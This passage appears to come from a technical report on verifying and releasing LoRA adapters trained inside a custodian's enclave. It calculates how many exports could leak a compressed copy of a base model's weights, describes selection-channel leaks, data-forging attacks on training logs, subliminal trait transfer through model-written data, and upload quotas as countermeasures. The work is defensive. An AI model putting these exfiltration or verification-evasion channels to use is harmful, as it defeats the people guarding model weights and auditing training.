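If the custodian re-runs the medical fine-tune and every hash matches, it knows that the declared data, settings and seed produced the adapter. It still doesn't know whether the adapter is safe to release, because a run with harmful inputs can be reproduced just as exactly. A researcher can choose her data or loss so that the adapter carries information about the base model, even when she runs the training exactly as declared. Such a run can also produce an adapter that recites patients' records or answers requests the base model would refuse.

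The custodian has no reliable way to measure how much an adapter reveals about the base model, but it can calculate upper limits.

### The size of the file

A file can't carry more information than it has bits. The researcher's adapter has 42 million parameters at 2 bytes each, or 84 megabytes. The base model is 16 gigabytes, so one export can contain at most about 0.5 per cent of it, and about 190 exports would equal its size.

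Leaking a useful copy of a model can take fewer than 190 exports, because the copy can be much smaller than the original. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost little accuracy when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. At the same rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would fit into 1.15 gigabytes, or 14 exports.

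The rank has a large effect on these numbers:

| Rank | Size at 2 bytes per parameter | Exports equal to the full base model | Exports equal to a 1.15 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 MB | about 3,050 | 220 |
| 4 | 21 MB | about 760 | 55 |
| 16 | 84 MB | about 190 | 14 |
| 64 | 336 MB | about 48 | 4 |

A custodian can therefore ask researchers to use the lowest rank that works for their project. It can also cap the total amount of data they export. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes such a cap for the servers that answer users' requests. Model weights are so large that a limit on outgoing data might stop a thief from stealing them even after taking complete control of the servers. An enclave that exports a few adapters a month can set a much tighter limit than a service with millions of users.

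### Why ordinary adapters carry far less

The limit assumes that every bit of the file describes the base model. In an ordinary fine-tune, most of them don't. For one weight matrix, let xₜ be the layer's input at token t, and δₜ the change in the loss when the layer's output changes. The gradient for the full matrix is

G = Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ

and the gradients for the adapter's two matrices are

∇B = (α/r) G Aᵀ

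∇A = (α/r) Bᵀ G

The frozen weights W₀ affect the adapter only through x and δ, which depend on how the base model responds to the medical questions. Each training step sums the contributions of about 13,000 tokens. Even if every number in the adapter gave an exact equation about the base model, there would be about 190 unknown weights for each equation.

Much of the file is also unrelated to the base model. Some of it reflects the medical data, which the researcher already has. Nearly half the parameters are in the A matrices, which start from random values generated with the custodian's seed and may change only slightly during training.

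This argument depends on the data being ordinary, while the size limit holds whatever data the researcher chose. The size limit is also the only one of the two that the custodian can add up across exports. If the custodian approved 200 rank-16 adapters a month, the monthly exports would total 16.8 gigabytes, more than the whole base model. Each adapter might be harmless, but the custodian would be relying entirely on its reviewers to have judged every one correctly.

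### Choosing among finished runs

A researcher can also convey information by choosing which adapter to export. If she has n finished runs and exports one, the choice can convey at most

log₂(n) bits

Choosing one of 1,000 runs to export can leak about 10 bits, and choosing one of the 80 adapters in the sweep described earlier can leak 6.3. If she exports ten of the 1,000 runs, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible selections, so her choice can leak 78 bits, which is still less than 10 bytes. These figures cover only the choice of what to export. The contents of the files count towards the size limit.

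Ten bits could answer a few yes-or-no questions about something confidential, but they are useless for copying weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) found in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that ten bits can still have some value. The researchers let a small language model ask a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. On school mathematics problems that only stronger models had solved, the small model then got 23 per cent right. But it got 19 per cent right when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from thinking again.

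The custodian can remove even this channel by having the researcher register a selection rule before training, such as "export the run with the lowest validation loss". The custodian's software then applies the rule to choose the run.

### Could other data have produced the same weights?

A successful replay shows that the declared data can produce the adapter. It rules out other data only if no other dataset can lead to the same weights.

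Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that they can, at least approximately. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their records. A training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. A company could therefore leave its model unchanged and rewrite the log:

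(W₀, x₀), (W₁, x₁), … → (W₀, x̃₀), (W₁, x̃₁), …

The checkpoints W stay the same, but the new batches x̃ no longer contain the deleted record. To find a replacement batch, the researchers drew many random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update was closest to the original update. They call this forging and conclude that neither the weights nor the checkpoints can prove that a record was absent from training, so a verifier has to examine the training process itself.

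*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the proof that a forgery can exist for any tolerance above zero: the forger chooses the batches freely and can draw endlessly from a data distribution in which no single example has a positive probability. None of these hold for the medical fine-tune, because the custodian's seed determines the batches, the dataset is finite, and there are only finitely many possible texts of limited length.

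#### How close real forgeries come

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors from forged batches with the numerical noise of honest replays on four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. When they replaced every example in a batch, the error in the forged updates was at least 10,000 times the largest error in an honest replay for 32-bit and float16 training, and 100 times for bfloat16.

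Replacing a single example in a batch of 100 was much harder to detect. In bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise, so a verifier who allowed for that noise could have accepted the forgery. Deterministic replay on the same hardware would have caught the swap, because the verifier would then allow no error.

A forgery with exactly the same gradient would pass either way. Suliman and colleagues prove that no such forgery exists for a fully connected network if each batch contains one example. For larger batches, they prove that exact forgeries exist when the first hidden layer is narrow enough, which requires fewer units than the batch has examples. But the altered images can contain impossible pixel values, and the researchers conjecture that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible.

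*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions a verifier can check at a particular checkpoint. If they hold, no other set of examples could have produced that training step. All the checkpoints the researchers sampled met them, though Suliman and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only existing forging methods, which take replacement examples from the original dataset.

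Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove for several types of model that only a tiny share of possible data could forge a given step. They argue that forged batches must therefore look unusual, so statistical tests could detect them. This doesn't follow, because a near-copy of the original record also belongs to that tiny share and would look normal. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes an attack of this kind, which replaces an example with its closest neighbour in the same class.

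#### What the custodian can claim

When the custodian releases its own copy, it knows the training data without inferring it from the weights, because its machine ran the training and read only the registered files. It can therefore sign a statement that this run used no other dataset, even if another dataset could in theory have led to the same result.

Replaying the declared training run can't show that the registered files weren't derived from other data. A reworded copy of a confidential record can teach the model much the same thing as the original. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) treats paraphrasing and distillation (training on another model's outputs) as two ways of using someone's data without declaring it. A replay would succeed in both cases, because the researcher did train on the declared text. The paper's tests include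 rank-16 adapters and two collections of medical conversations.

#### The data trust, a harder case

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, wanted to verify that no other data was used without controlling the training. They proposed a public trust that would collect data from the internet and license it to AI companies for a share of their revenue. A company would promise to train only on the trust's data, and the trust would check in three ways:

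- It would plant secret inputs and answers in the data, then test whether the finished model knew them.
- It would use proof-of-learning to check that the company had used no other dataset.
- It would ask the company's computing provider to compare the hash of the deployed model with that of the verified one.

The second check is the hardest. The company would write the log on machines the trust doesn't control, and the trust would replay only some of the steps. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no formal security guarantee. Even a modest amount of undeclared data could matter to the artists and writers the trust would represent, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect copyright violations because it misses small additions.

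The trust could make the claim confidently if companies trained inside its own enclave, or if it repeated every run in full. Either would be extremely expensive for a large model, but not for an adapter.

### Reviews that must accompany the check

#### Data and loss

The custodian should accept only the approved losses described earlier and have the data reviewed. Software can scan every record for duplicates, unusual characters and text that matches confidential documents. A person should also read a random sample. If 200 of the 20,000 medical questions are suspect, a sample of 300 will include at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If only 20 are suspect, the chance falls to 26 per cent, so reading a sample can't replace the scan.

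The custodian also has to test what the adapter does. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* argues that a model can misbehave even if its dataset never contained the offending material.

#### Data made with the base model

Text that the base model wrote needs special scrutiny because a person can read all of it and find nothing wrong. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained adapters for a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" before training, and in 50.4 per cent after training with a rank-32 adapter.

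The effect fell to 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed the system prompt (the standing instructions) that the student had seen in training. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1. But a custodian can't rely on the effect being fragile, because a different system prompt raised the figure to 97.9 per cent at rank 8. Limiting the rank wouldn't reliably prevent it either, because at ranks below 64 most of the effect came from a single direction in each adapter update.

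*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher's traits also passed to a student through ordinary prose, in faithful paraphrases that a keyword search couldn't distinguish from harmless text. Testing only for the teacher's own trait may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the original.

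Although these experiments involved preferences rather than stolen weights, they show that reading the data can't establish what it will teach a model. The custodian should therefore use its own software to generate any text that comes from the base model, and keep the prompts and settings. It should refuse data derived from the model's internals, such as weights, activations or gradients, unless a second reviewer can explain why the project needs it and what the adapter could reveal.

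#### Limits and logs

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends rate limits, quotas and fixed formats for everything leaving a system that holds model weights, along with strong identity checks and rapid withdrawal of access. It reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data to guard against exfiltration.

The custodian should set a quota in megabytes for the adapters each project can export, and also limit the total across all projects, since several researchers could work together. A project quota of 500 megabytes would allow five rank-16 adapters from the 8-billion-parameter model. That quota is less than half the size of the compressed copy described above, but three projects that used their full quotas would together exceed the size of that copy.

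The custodian's list of issued seeds, including those for stopped and discarded runs, also provides n. The custodian needs this number to calculate how much information a researcher's choice could convey.

### Three decisions

The following requests are invented. In each one, the adapter has rank 16 and the base model has 8 billion parameters.

In the medical fine-tune, the researcher trained on 20,000 questions with written answers, using a standard loss. She made three runs and registered in advance that she would export the one with the lowest validation loss. All 50 checkpoints match in the rerun. The scan and the reader find nothing suspicious, none of the text came from the base model, and the adapter doesn't reproduce its training data verbatim in tests. This is her project's second export, which brings the project's total to 168 megabytes.

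The custodian should approve the request and release its own copy, rounded to 16 bits. Its statement should list the input hashes, the number of runs, the selection rule and the reviews. The adapter could in theory still carry up to 84 megabytes of information about the base model, but there is no sign in the data, the loss or the choice of run that it carries more than an ordinary fine-tune does.

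Another researcher fine-tuned the model to summarise contracts. When the run is replayed, the first 49 segments match the recorded checkpoints bit for bit, but the last segment doesn't match the final checkpoint. Two replays of that segment agree with each other, which rules out noise in the replay. The recorded weights differ only slightly from the replayed ones, and both adapters get the same test scores.

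The custodian should refuse to release the researcher's file, because even a small difference could contain hidden data. The custodian should also hold back its own copy while someone checks the GPU's error records and the list of programs that were running. If the records show a hardware fault, the custodian can release its copy and note the fault. If nobody can explain the mismatch, it should treat the case as a possible security incident and pause the researcher's other exports. Offering her a new run immediately would remove the incentive to find out what happened.

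A third researcher trained on 8,000 records that look like random letters and digits. She says they are customer messages that she encoded to protect privacy. Every checkpoint matches, and the loss function is on the approved list.

The custodian should refuse this export too. The exact match shows that these records produced the adapter, but nobody has been able to review what they contain. She can resubmit with the original messages and the program that encoded them. The custodian can then read the messages and run the program to confirm that it produces the registered file. If she can't share the messages even inside the enclave, the adapter should stay there, and she can ask to export a short table of test scores instead.

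Some legitimate datasets, such as protein sequences or sensor measurements, are also hard to read. The custodian should find a specialist who can check where such data came from and whether it looks as it should. If no one can do that, the custodian should still refuse approval.
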